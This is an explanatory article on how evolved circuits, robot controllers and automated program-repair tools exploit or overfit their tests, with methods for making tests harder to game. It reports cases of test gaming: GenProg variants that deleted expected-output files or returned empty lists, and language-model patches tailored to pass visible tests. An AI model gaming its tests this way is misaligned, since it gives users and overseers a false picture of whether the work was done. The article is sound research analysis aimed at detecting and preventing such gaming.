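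Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Thompson shaded them grey in the diagram and suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Holding one of the grey cells at the top left constant did little harm, causing stray pulses or a slight delay. Holding the one at the bottom right constant badly damaged performance, although no other cell used its output. Thompson and a colleague later found that the grey cells lay on or next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and that small changes in those delays had similar effects in a simulation. They could not fully explain how the circuit measured the length of a wave.

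### What happened when Thompson moved and heated it

The chip's case was at about 31 °C during evolution, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit still distinguished the tones at both temperatures, but less cleanly. The output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time at 43 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time at 23.5 °C.

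The circuit also worked at frequencies it had not been given before, so it had not merely adapted to the two test tones. At its normal temperature, it gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz.

Thompson then loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations in the new region, performance was perfect again. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original corner, the best circuit again did worse, but another member worked perfectly.

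Popular retellings often make the circuit more fragile than this. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* correctly reports that moving it could reduce its fitness, but then describes a hypothetical self-programming successor that would work only on one chip and in one place. People often describe Thompson's own circuit that way, but the 1996 results, which include no trial on a second chip, do not support this. Thompson later tried the circuit on a second chip, where it performed worse. Another common claim is that disabling any of the unconnected cells made the circuit fail, but this was true of one cell at most.

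A more recent circuit does fit the legend. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used a modern chip to evolve a circuit that produced pulses at a chosen rate. They loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. On two, it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. At 62 °C, the pulses on the original chip became much faster and then stopped, but they returned to normal when it cooled.

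Some of this variation comes from the chips themselves. When Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips, its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of about 6 per cent. Their evolved circuit was also less reliable than Thompson's, and its rate varied by as much as 100 pulses per second even on its own chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new circuit evolved for Thompson's original tone task on current hardware, so his success did not depend on one unusual chip from the 1990s.

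### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, at 25 kHz. Oscillators usually need a capacitor to set their timing, and Layzell provided only ten transistors, plugged into a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score as

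fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency and k a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. The score used 20 measurements taken over two thousandths of a second.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, and nothing evolved in early trials when Layzell rewarded only real oscillation. The formula therefore includes *a*, which gives credit for any strong output, even noise. Layzell also gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or less, to guard against interference from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz.

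Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but Layzell found with an oscilloscope that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, and that the signals stayed steady just long enough to satisfy the test.

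To pick up radio signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When someone brought a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched earth. This supports the explanation, because a circuit with such a sensitive input should respond that way. The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is weaker, since Bird and Layzell mention no attempt to switch the computers off.

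Other evolved circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because current was flowing to earth through it. A simulated version worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation. Some successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits relied on a small electric charge left by that sequence.

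### Exploits, overfitting and unusual solutions

Sims's tall creatures would fall over in the real world too and earn the same undeserved points for speed, so they are scoring exploits. The twitching swimmers would go nowhere in real water. They were fast only in one simulator, so they are a case of overfitting, but a test with new creatures or new starting positions in that simulator would not have revealed it. A held-out test detects overfitting only if it changes what the candidates have adapted to.

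| Case | Type | A change that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that fell over | Scoring exploit | Letting the body settle before scoring |
| Jumpers that turned upside down | Scoring exploit | Scoring whichever block is lowest at each moment |
| Circuits that copied their input | Scoring exploit | Correcting for the integrator's error |
| Twitching swimmers, vibrating robots, the aircraft brake | Overfitting to the simulator | A more accurate simulator |
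| Networks that alternated between eating and refusing | Overfitting to the order | Shuffling the items |
| The radio | Both | A longer measurement, or a room without computers |
| Thompson's final circuit | Valid solution, partly overfitted | Other temperatures and other parts of the chip |

None of these is test recognition, because the candidates, unlike Ofria's organisms, had no life outside the test.

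Whether an odd solution counts as a failure also depends on what the designer wanted. Feldt's brake was useless as a brake, but it led to early work on using evolution to find software bugs. The radio was useless as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell regard it as a rare example of a device that built its own sensor. The only earlier example they know of is an electrochemical "ear" from 1958, which the cybernetician Gordon Pask made by growing metal threads in a chemical solution until they could distinguish two tones. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance what a simulated circuit can sense. Physical circuits aren't limited in this way, which also makes physical tests hard to secure, since nobody can list everything in a room that might affect a circuit.

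Thompson's circuit did the job it evolved for, with far fewer parts than a conventional design would probably need. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, took the approach further in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). They evolved transistor circuits that used a poor-quality camera to steer a real wheeled robot to a target hidden from most of its arena. The controllers evolved on the real chip, connected to a simulated robot, and then worked on the physical robot. In separate experiments, the team selected circuits for working in several areas of the chip instead of one, and obtained controllers that did.

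## Evolved programs that passed the tests without doing the job

Case reports like those above can't show how often a solution that passes its test is bad, but researchers have counted such cases in automated program repair. The solutions there are patches, small changes to a program's source code, and anyone who has the patches can retest them.

### How GenProg repairs a program

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool of the same name that uses genetic programming to fix bugs in ordinary C programs. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests. The program fails at least one test because of the bug. It passes most of the others, and those define the behavior that a fix must preserve.

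GenProg first records which statements run during the failing test, since the bug is probably among them. It then makes a population of variants by deleting some of these statements or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program. It never writes a new statement, on the assumption that the right code is probably already somewhere in the program. A variant's fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes. Selection and mutation repeat until one variant passes every test or time runs out.

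### Three unwanted repairs

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described some of its failures in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, later retold three of them.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which has no items out of order. This scoring exploit disappeared when the testers added more tests. In another project, the experimenters limited each variant's processor time to stop programs from running forever. Some variants exploited this limit by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time.

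In the third case, the tests compared a variant's output with correct output stored in files. One variant deleted those files and printed nothing. According to Lehman and colleagues, the test function gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing, so many plainly broken programs got perfect scores at once. Weimer's slides confirm the deletion, but only the later account by Lehman and colleagues mentions its effect on the rest of the population.

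Here one variant changed the measurement for every program, whereas a creature that falls over raises only its own score and passes the trick only to its descendants. The variant's peers scored perfectly without any change in their own code, so selection could no longer favor good repairs over broken ones. Someone who inspected a top-scoring program might have found nothing suspicious in it, because a different program had deleted the files. A held-out test that relied on the same files would have failed in the same way. Keeping the answers where candidates cannot write to them prevents this.

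Weimer also describes a web server with a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. None of the five original tests used POST for its normal purpose, and GenProg's repair removed POST altogether. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. Weimer recommends asking of any test, "Can the empty program pass it?"

### An audit of the published patches

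GenProg's creators reported in 2012 that the tool had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked this claim and similar claims about two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They applied each published patch, recompiled the program and compared its output on every test input with the correct output. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 produced wrong output on at least one test they had supposedly passed.

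Qi and colleagues studied the other 110 by hand. Only 5 were correct, and these fixed 2 of the 105 defects. For every passing patch they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that exposed the fault, so the count does not rest on their opinion alone.

| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that really passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
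| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali, which only removes code | – | 27 of 105 | 3 |

*Counts from Qi and colleagues, who examined the first five RSRepair patches for each defect.*

The 304 patches passed because the scoring was faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches produced wrong output. The test script for the programming language PHP is written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version, so the tests relied on the code they were testing. GenProg also discarded the part of the exit code that records a crash, so a patch that crashed PHP could pass. Weimer had described the same fault in 2013, when one of GenProg's repairs made PHP crash every time.

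The other 105 incorrect patches gave the right output on every test but failed on other inputs, so they were overfitted. In all, about three quarters of GenProg's published patches exploited the scoring, a quarter were overfitted to the tests, and one per cent were correct.

Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches that passed were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single command to return or exit early. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so a program with the feature removed could pass the whole suite. Some libtiff patches removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Other patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

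This led Qi and colleagues to build Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement, and it has at most 1,700 changes to try per defect. Kali did at least as well as the other three tools. It's a good control, because a score is very little evidence of the ability to repair programs if a tool that only removes functionality can match it. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) uses a Java version of Kali to judge the tests themselves, because if deleting code makes a failing test pass, the tests probably never specified what that code was for.

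### What better tests changed

Qi and colleagues also corrected the scoring, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the incorrect patches but didn't lead to correct ones, largely because GenProg could seldom have built a correct patch. SPR, a tool from the same MIT group, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches.

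Evolution also had little guidance from the test scores. Most of the defects came with only one failing test, so no partial repair could score higher than the unrepaired program. Qi and colleagues point out that genetic search can easily turn into random search under these conditions. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg did. So trying many variants and keeping any that passed a weak test was probably enough to produce these false repairs, without many generations of gradual adaptation.

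In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues, including GenProg co-creator Claire Le Goues, used much smaller programs, which they could test more thoroughly. They collected 998 faulty versions of six exercises from a beginners' programming course, with model answers of 13 to 24 lines. Each exercise had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a program called KLEE generated most of the other from the model answer, so that the tests exercised every branch of it. The repair tool used one set, and the researchers held out the other to test its repairs.

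In the main experiment, GenProg tried to repair the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. For 60 per cent of them, it found a patch that passed all the tests it was given. These patches passed a median of 75 per cent and a mean of 69 per cent of the held-out tests. TrpAutoRepair, later renamed RSRepair, did about equally well. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair often made it worse.

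Smith and colleagues also varied the number of tests, giving the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's set. More tests led to better patches on average, although the number of tests explained little of the variation. The source of the tests mattered more. Patches built with KLEE's tests did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on KLEE's, even though KLEE's tests covered every branch of the model answer. Trimming unnecessary edits from patches, as GenProg normally does, made no measurable difference to overfitting. Students, who could see how many of the instructor's tests they had passed but not the tests themselves, overfitted about as much as the tools.

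### Why programs overfit so easily

One exercise asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program handled most cases but returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, working with KLEE's six tests, produced a patch that in effect returned the third number if the second was smaller than the first.

Only one of the six tests, with the input 2, 0, 1, had a second number smaller than the first. The patch passed it because the third number happened to be the median. The patch failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's original program had failed only one. Given 6, 2, 8, the patch returned 8, and given 8, 6, 2, it returned 2, although the median is 6 both times.

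The patch was easy to find because the student had already written the comparison it needed, and GenProg only had to move it. A conditional statement lets a program treat some inputs differently from all others, so a patch can satisfy one test without changing the other results. This is harder in a physical device, whose behaviour usually changes gradually with its input. Thompson's tone circuit evolved with only two frequencies but also responded sensibly to many others.

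Deleting code is even easier. A search can delete any statement, whereas a real repair often needs logic that the program doesn't contain. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on GenProg, reports that about 30 per cent of random changes to source code do no harm. This is part of the reason random repair works at all, but it also gives a search many altered programs that produce the same test results as the original.

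### The defence of repair by testing

Le Goues and colleagues accept in the retrospective that tests are always incomplete, so a program can pass them without meeting the full requirements. But few real programs have a complete formal specification, and relying on tests let GenProg work on ordinary software. They regard GenProg mainly as an existence proof that a computer could generate useful patches for real bugs.

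They also argue that later audits are too strict in treating the developers' fix as the standard. GenProg repaired a vulnerability in the directory server OpenLDAP by removing a faulty loop. The repair limited the program to 127 kinds of request tag, while the developers' fix had no such limit. But OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

Deleting a feature can be acceptable too. In one experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server's copy of PHP but stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. Le Goues and colleagues replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, and the share whose results changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If an attack is under way and nobody is available to write a proper fix, such a patch may be better than none.

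These arguments work well against an audit that only compares patches with the developer's version, but less well against the audit by Qi and colleagues. They found that most of the patches failed GenProg's own tests, and they gave a specific failing input for each of the others they rejected. The retrospective doesn't dispute the count of two repaired defects. Two of GenProg's creators also contributed to the audits. Qi and colleagues thank Weimer for commenting on a draft of theirs, and Le Goues worked on the one by Smith and colleagues.

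Martin Rinard, who worked on the first audit, complained in a letter to Communications of the ACM that GenProg's website still didn't show the corrected results. In the letter, which was about a December 2019 article on program repair, Rinard also wrote that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the programs did, which leaves 69 real ones. Prophet, a tool from Rinard's own group that learns from human patches, is much better than GenProg and fixed 18 of these correctly. For another 21, more than half of the defects it appeared to fix, it produced patches that passed the tests but were wrong.

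Other audits of the older tools found similar rates. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study of C programs in which 73 to 81 per cent of patches were overfitted. It also gives a rate of 92 to 98 per cent for the tools that Qi and colleagues examined, but that range seems to include defects for which a tool found no passing patch. Of the patches that really passed, 89 to 95 per cent were overfitted.

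A fairly crude extra check can catch many of these overfitted patches. Yang and colleagues (2017) generated new test inputs, without specifying the correct outputs, and rejected patches that caused crashes or memory errors. This removed 321 of 427 overfitted patches produced by GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR.

### Patches written by language models

Most repair tools now use language models, which can write new logic instead of only copying and deleting existing code. Researchers usually test them on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The benchmark gives the tool the report and the code, then checks its patch with hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected for quality.

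Passing patches on SWE-bench are wrong much less often than passing patches were in 2015. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines three systems on SWE-bench Verified and finds that an average of 7.8 per cent of passing patches are wrong. Some wrong patches pass because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix, so a patch can break something else unnoticed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of 251 patches written by a GPT-4-based agent, in which 12.75 per cent were incorrect but passed.

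The largest audit is *SWE-ABS* (2026), which covers 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents at the top of the leaderboard. Strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 per cent. In one task, the original test used only text passwords. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting other kinds of password to text, but failed a test that used a non-text password. The higher rate comes from a stricter check, so it doesn't mean that newer models are worse. Some of the added tests may also check for behaviour not requested in the original report.

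SWE-bench hides its tests, so these audits don't show what happens when a tool revises a patch to pass a particular test. Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues (2025) studied this on 449 tasks in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*. One tool wrote a patch from each task's issue report, and another wrote a test from the same report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed this visible test, but 50 of those (21.8 per cent) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33 per cent) failed them. Nobody had yet revised the patches to pass the visible test, so these rates mainly reflect how weak or mistaken the visible tests were.

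When a patch failed the visible test, the model could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, this produced 22 more passes, about two thirds of which failed the hidden tests. These tasks were probably harder than average, so the increase from a fifth to two thirds overstates the effect of revision. But some of the patches were clearly fitted to the test. One patch, for a bug involving quotation marks, called a text-replacement function three times just to produce the output the test required.

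Ahmed and colleagues then hid the visible test from the model and told it only that its patch had failed. Between 57 and 72 per cent of the new passes were still wrong, depending on the model and what other information it received. A test can therefore stop being a held-out test even if its contents are hidden, because a pass-or-fail result is enough to guide revisions. Overall, revision still helped slightly more than it harmed, with a net gain of four solved tasks for Claude.

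*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) includes newer models than those two and uses 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Under good conditions, the models' patches usually stop the original input from triggering the bug. They pass the developers' own tests much less often, and newer models are only marginally better at this. The paper concludes that models are getting better at suppressing symptoms without producing the fix the developers wanted. However, a sound patch can fail a developer's test by solving the problem in a different way, as Le Goues and colleagues argue about GenProg. This could also explain part of the slow progress, since even a more capable model can't predict an arbitrary design choice.

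## Experiments that changed the test: noise, fresh samples and evolving opponents

When Ellefsen's team shuffled the food and poison, or GenProg's auditors added tests, they were repairing a test that had already failed. These repairs suggest causes, but they usually lack a comparison group. Other researchers have changed the test as an experiment and measured what evolved. Most of them worked on robots evolved in simulation, on genetic programming, or on coevolution, in which the tests or opponents evolve together with the candidates.

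### Robots evolved with too little noise and too much

Testing every candidate on a real robot is slow and wears out the machine, so researchers usually evolve controllers in a simulator and load only the winners onto the robot. The winners often perform worse there than in simulation, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

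In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether realistic noise in a simulator would narrow the gap between simulation and reality. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how much its sensor readings and movements varied, then built three versions of a simulator: one with no noise, one with noise at the measured standard deviation, and one with noise at twice that level.

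In one task, the robots had to cover as much ground as possible in a half-metre-square arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders. In the other, they had to drive towards a desk lamp. Jakobi and colleagues ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, making 30 runs. Each run began with 64 random neural networks and made 1,000 evaluations, each averaging two 20-second trials. The team then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored each one out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. They gave a second mark for how good and robust the behaviour was in simulation.

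| Noise in the simulator | Match with reality, avoiding obstacles | Match with reality, seeking light | Quality, avoiding obstacles | Quality, seeking light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

*Average marks out of ten, for five controllers in each cell.*

Over both tasks, the match averaged 7.9 with the measured noise, 5.9 with none and 6.1 with double that amount. If we take the marks at face value, gaps of this size would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred tries. But the experimenters gave the marks themselves and mention no attempt to hide which simulator each controller came from. The individual failures are more convincing than the averages, because Jakobi and colleagues could explain how they happened.

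One controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees in the simulator. The same situation always produced the same response there, so the simulated robot kept circling the room and scored well. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path and ran into things, because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

A light-seeking controller had the opposite problem. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot pointed straight at the lamp, too little light reached either sensor to register. In the simulator with double noise, random jumps pushed both readings over the threshold often enough to move the robot forward. On the real robot, the readings stayed too low, and the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. The controller's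 match with reality was marked 2 out of 10, the lowest mark of the 30.

Both controllers were overfitted, one to a test without noise and the other to a test with it. Adding randomness to a test therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit, because a population can adapt to the same kind of randomness in every trial, just as it can adapt to a fixed feature of the test.

Without noise, controllers evolved that did very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. But noise also makes the scores less reliable. When there was too much, the same genome could get very different scores in two identical evaluations, so selection often kept the wrong genome. More trials per evaluation would help, but each run would take longer.

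Matching the noise to the robot became an established method at Sussex. In 2020, Garvie and colleagues built the simulator for their transistor circuits the same way, using noise levels measured on their own robot's motors and sensors. They did not evolve a comparison group without the noise, so their successful transfer adds little evidence that the noise was the cause.

### Jakobi's rule: change it between trials

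The jittering robot led Jakobi to a more general rule. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, divides a simulation into two parts. The "base set" is the few interactions between robot and world that the designer wants the controller to use. The "implementation aspects" are everything the programmer had to fill in to make the simulation complete, such as the exact length of a corridor.

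The rule is to randomise every implementation aspect from one trial to the next, enough that no controller can reliably do well by depending on it. The features in the base set should also vary, but only by about as much as the simulator might be wrong. Each controller's score is its average over several trials, so controllers that work in only some versions of the simulation score lower than those that work in all of them.

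The important variation is between trials, because a controller can rely on noise that fluctuates during a trial in the same way every time. If the noise level changes from trial to trial, a controller that needs a lot of noise will fail whenever there is little. In Avida, Ofria's random test inputs similarly removed a reliable cue, though organisms could still pass by luck.

Jakobi tried the rule on two robots. The first was a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. As it drove down the first corridor, a light shone from one side, and at the junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the simulated robot had gone far enough down the first corridor, the program turned it through 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of another.

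The wall in front of the robot was now realistic, but there was also wall behind the robot, where a real maze would have an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 centimetres, the length of the first corridor between 40 and 60, and the starting angle by up to 22.5 degrees either way.

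A good network evolved in about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a workstation. The same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi ran one evolved network on the real robot 60 times, and it turned the right way every time. A third of those trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

The second robot was harder to simulate. It was a camera on a motorised frame, or gantry, that moved as if it were on wheels, and its task was to approach a white triangle rather than a white square. An earlier team had evolved controllers for this task on the gantry itself in about 36 hours. Those controllers were roughly 80 per cent reliable under certain lighting, but they failed if somebody opened the laboratory blinds, and they failed completely under lamps that flashed at different rates.

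Under the disco lights, a pixel aimed at a black wall could return any brightness from 0 to 13, and one aimed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. Jakobi put those two ranges in the base set and treated everything else about the lighting as an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the simulator chose whether values within the ranges would flicker over time, change as the robot turned, or stay fixed. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling returned arbitrary values, so the robot could not rely on them.

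One network evolved in this simulator reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials with the disco lights on. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was standing in the light, polishing the gantry's rails. In three others, the robot was slow to find the triangle and ran out of time.

The controllers evolved on the real gantry were tested under real physics, but only in a narrow range of lighting. The simulator's lighting was inaccurate in nearly every respect, but the inaccuracies differed each time, and the simulator produced the more reliable controller. So a realistic test can be easier to overfit than an unrealistic one that varies.

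These results are less conclusive than they look. Sixty successes in a row make it unlikely that this network fails much more than 5 per cent of the time, but Jakobi reports real-world trials for only one network per task. The experiments also had no comparison group that evolved in the same simulators without the randomisation. The gantry result can be compared with the earlier controllers, but Jakobi had also changed the design of the neural network.

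### What randomisation costs and what it misses

Jakobi changed the network because repeated runs with the old design failed to produce a reliable controller in the randomised simulator. The main drawback of the rule is that a candidate has to cope with every version of the test at once, and beyond some amount of variation no evolved candidate can. The gantry network took nearly 6,000 generations.

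A randomised simulator also rules out solutions that depend on anything the designer left out of it. Jakobi calls Thompson's tone circuit a beautiful example of what evolution can do when free to use any physical effect, and accepts that minimal simulations don't allow this.

Listing the implementation aspects is the hardest step, since many are accidents of programming that nobody notices, like the fixed order of food and poison in Ellefsen's experiment. The designer must also decide how widely to vary each feature. Pinville, Koos and colleagues point out in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that much of the work on robustness concerns new situations close to those used for evaluation. Broader generalisation is harder to achieve without assumptions about what the new situations will be.

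Randomising a test doesn't remove exploits of its scoring rule, because the rule stays the same, as it does in a held-out test scored the same way. A system can also still recognise the test if the random versions share a cue, like the chalk in the vacuum cleaner's test rooms, because Jakobi's argument holds only when the versions of an unwanted feature have nothing in common.

Engineers who train robots by trial and error in simulators now use much the same method under the name domain randomisation.

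### Selecting for transfer as well as performance

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a way to find out during evolution where the simulator is wrong, so that the algorithm can take its limits into account. Randomisation does not use this information. Their paper *The Transferability Approach*, published the same year, reports the full experiments. Their starting hypothesis is that the controllers with the highest simulated scores often get them by exploiting whatever the simulator models badly.

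Their method gives every controller two scores, one for its performance in the simulator and one that estimates how differently it would behave on the real robot. From time to time, the program runs a controller on the robot and measures the difference between its real and simulated behaviour. A statistical model uses these few measurements to predict the difference for all the controllers that are run only in the simulator.

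Selection keeps the controllers that no other controller beats on both scores. In an invented example, vacuum cleaner X collects 90 grams in the simulator with a predicted discrepancy of 50, Y collects 70 with a discrepancy of 5, and Z collects 60 with a discrepancy of 20. Selection drops Z because Y is better on both scores. It keeps X and Y, and the designer decides at the end how much simulated performance to give up for a more trustworthy result.

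Koos and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged robot that had to walk. They compared it with methods that optimise directly on the robot, with a local search, and with a noise-based method modelled on Jakobi's. On both robots, their approach found controllers that performed and transferred well after only about ten experiments on the physical robot.

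Ten experiments take far less work than thousands, but the method needs a real robot during evolution, which Jakobi's doesn't. The real robot is also no longer a held-out test, because its results influence which controllers survive. Since most controllers have only a predicted discrepancy, selection can favour those for which the prediction is wrong. Testing the chosen controller again in new real-world conditions would guard against this.

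The second score directly penalises overfitting to the simulator, as in Sims's twitching swimmers. It should also penalise a controller that detects the simulator and behaves differently there, if the trials on the real robot resemble ordinary use. It doesn't help against scoring exploits that also work in reality. Sims's falling creatures, for instance, would have almost no discrepancy between simulation and reality.

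### A new sample of cases each generation

In genetic programming, the test is often a table of examples with known answers. One common use is to evolve a formula that predicts a number, such as how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, from a list of measurements. The standard method scores every formula on all the training examples in every generation. Over time, the formulas fit chance patterns in those examples, and their predictions for new examples get worse.

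In *Random Sampling Technique for Overfitting Control in Genetic Programming* (2012), Ivo Gonçalves, Sara Silva and two colleagues compared this method with scoring each generation on a new, small random sample of the training examples. They used three real datasets, two about drugs in the body and one from forestry, and measured the error on examples that evolution had never used. Random sampling reduced overfitting on all three datasets and lowered the error on unseen examples for two of them. It also produced considerably smaller formulas.

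If the examples are fixed, a small adjustment that fits one of them helps in every generation, so such adjustments build up. With a changing sample, the same adjustment helps only when that example comes up, and it may do harm in the next generation. Smaller formulas are consistent with this explanation, because a formula needs extra parts to fit exceptions.

The sample can be as small as a single example. That keeps overfitting low, but one example contains very little information about the general pattern. Gonçalves and Silva (2013) tried mixing generations scored on one example with generations scored on all the examples, either in a fixed rotation or at random. On three drug datasets, most of these mixtures generalised better than standard genetic programming.

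A random subset gives less information than the full collection, so a good formula can do badly on one unusual example and be eliminated. Sampling also can't supply examples that the designer never collected. If every example comes from one hospital, each random subset does too, and a formula can overfit the whole collection while doing well on every subset.

### Lexicase selection

Most selection methods reduce a candidate's results to one number. Lexicase selection, which the computer scientist Lee Spector introduced in 2012, keeps the results of the test cases separate. To choose a parent, the program shuffles the cases and keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first case. It then does the same with the second case among the remaining candidates, and continues until one candidate is left or the cases run out. It shuffles the cases again for each new parent.

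Suppose four programs face four tests.

| Program | Tests passed | Chance of being chosen by roulette wheel | Chance of being chosen by lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 43% | 75% |
| B | 1 and 2 | 29% | 0% |
| C | 4 | 14% | 25% |
| D | 3 | 14% | 0% |

*Invented example.*

Program C passes only test 4, but no other program passes that test, so C is the only candidate left whenever test 4 comes first. B passes two tests but never becomes a parent, because A passes both of them and a third. If test 4 represents a difficult part of the job, it makes sense to keep C, since recombination may later join its code with A's.

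Lexicase selection limits the damage from one kind of scoring exploit. An absurdly high result on one case counts only as the best result on that case, so it cannot outweigh all the others as the 600-gram vacuum cleaner's result did under roulette-wheel selection. But lexicase selection protects specialists of every kind, including those that have specialised in a weak test. If C passes test 4 by a trick, such as deleting the feature that the test uses, C is still chosen as a parent a quarter of the time.

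### Why smaller samples helped

Lexicase selection is slow when there are many cases. In *Random Subsampling Improves Performance in Lexicase Selection*, Hernandez, Lalejini, Ofria and colleagues (2019) modified it to use only a random fraction of the cases in each generation, a method now known as down-sampled lexicase selection. With 1,000 programs and 200 cases, a full generation needs 200,000 program runs. A 10 per cent sample needs 20,000, so the same computer time allows ten times as many generations.

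Down-sampled lexicase selection solved more problems for the same amount of computing. Helmuth and Spector (2021), in *Problem-Solving Benefits of Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, concluded that it helps mainly because evolution can examine more programs on the same budget, even though it examines each one less thoroughly. They also tested three other explanations and found evidence against each: that down-sampling reduces overfitting, as in the work of Gonçalves and Silva; that the changing cases act as a changing environment; and that the benefit comes from the larger number of generations.

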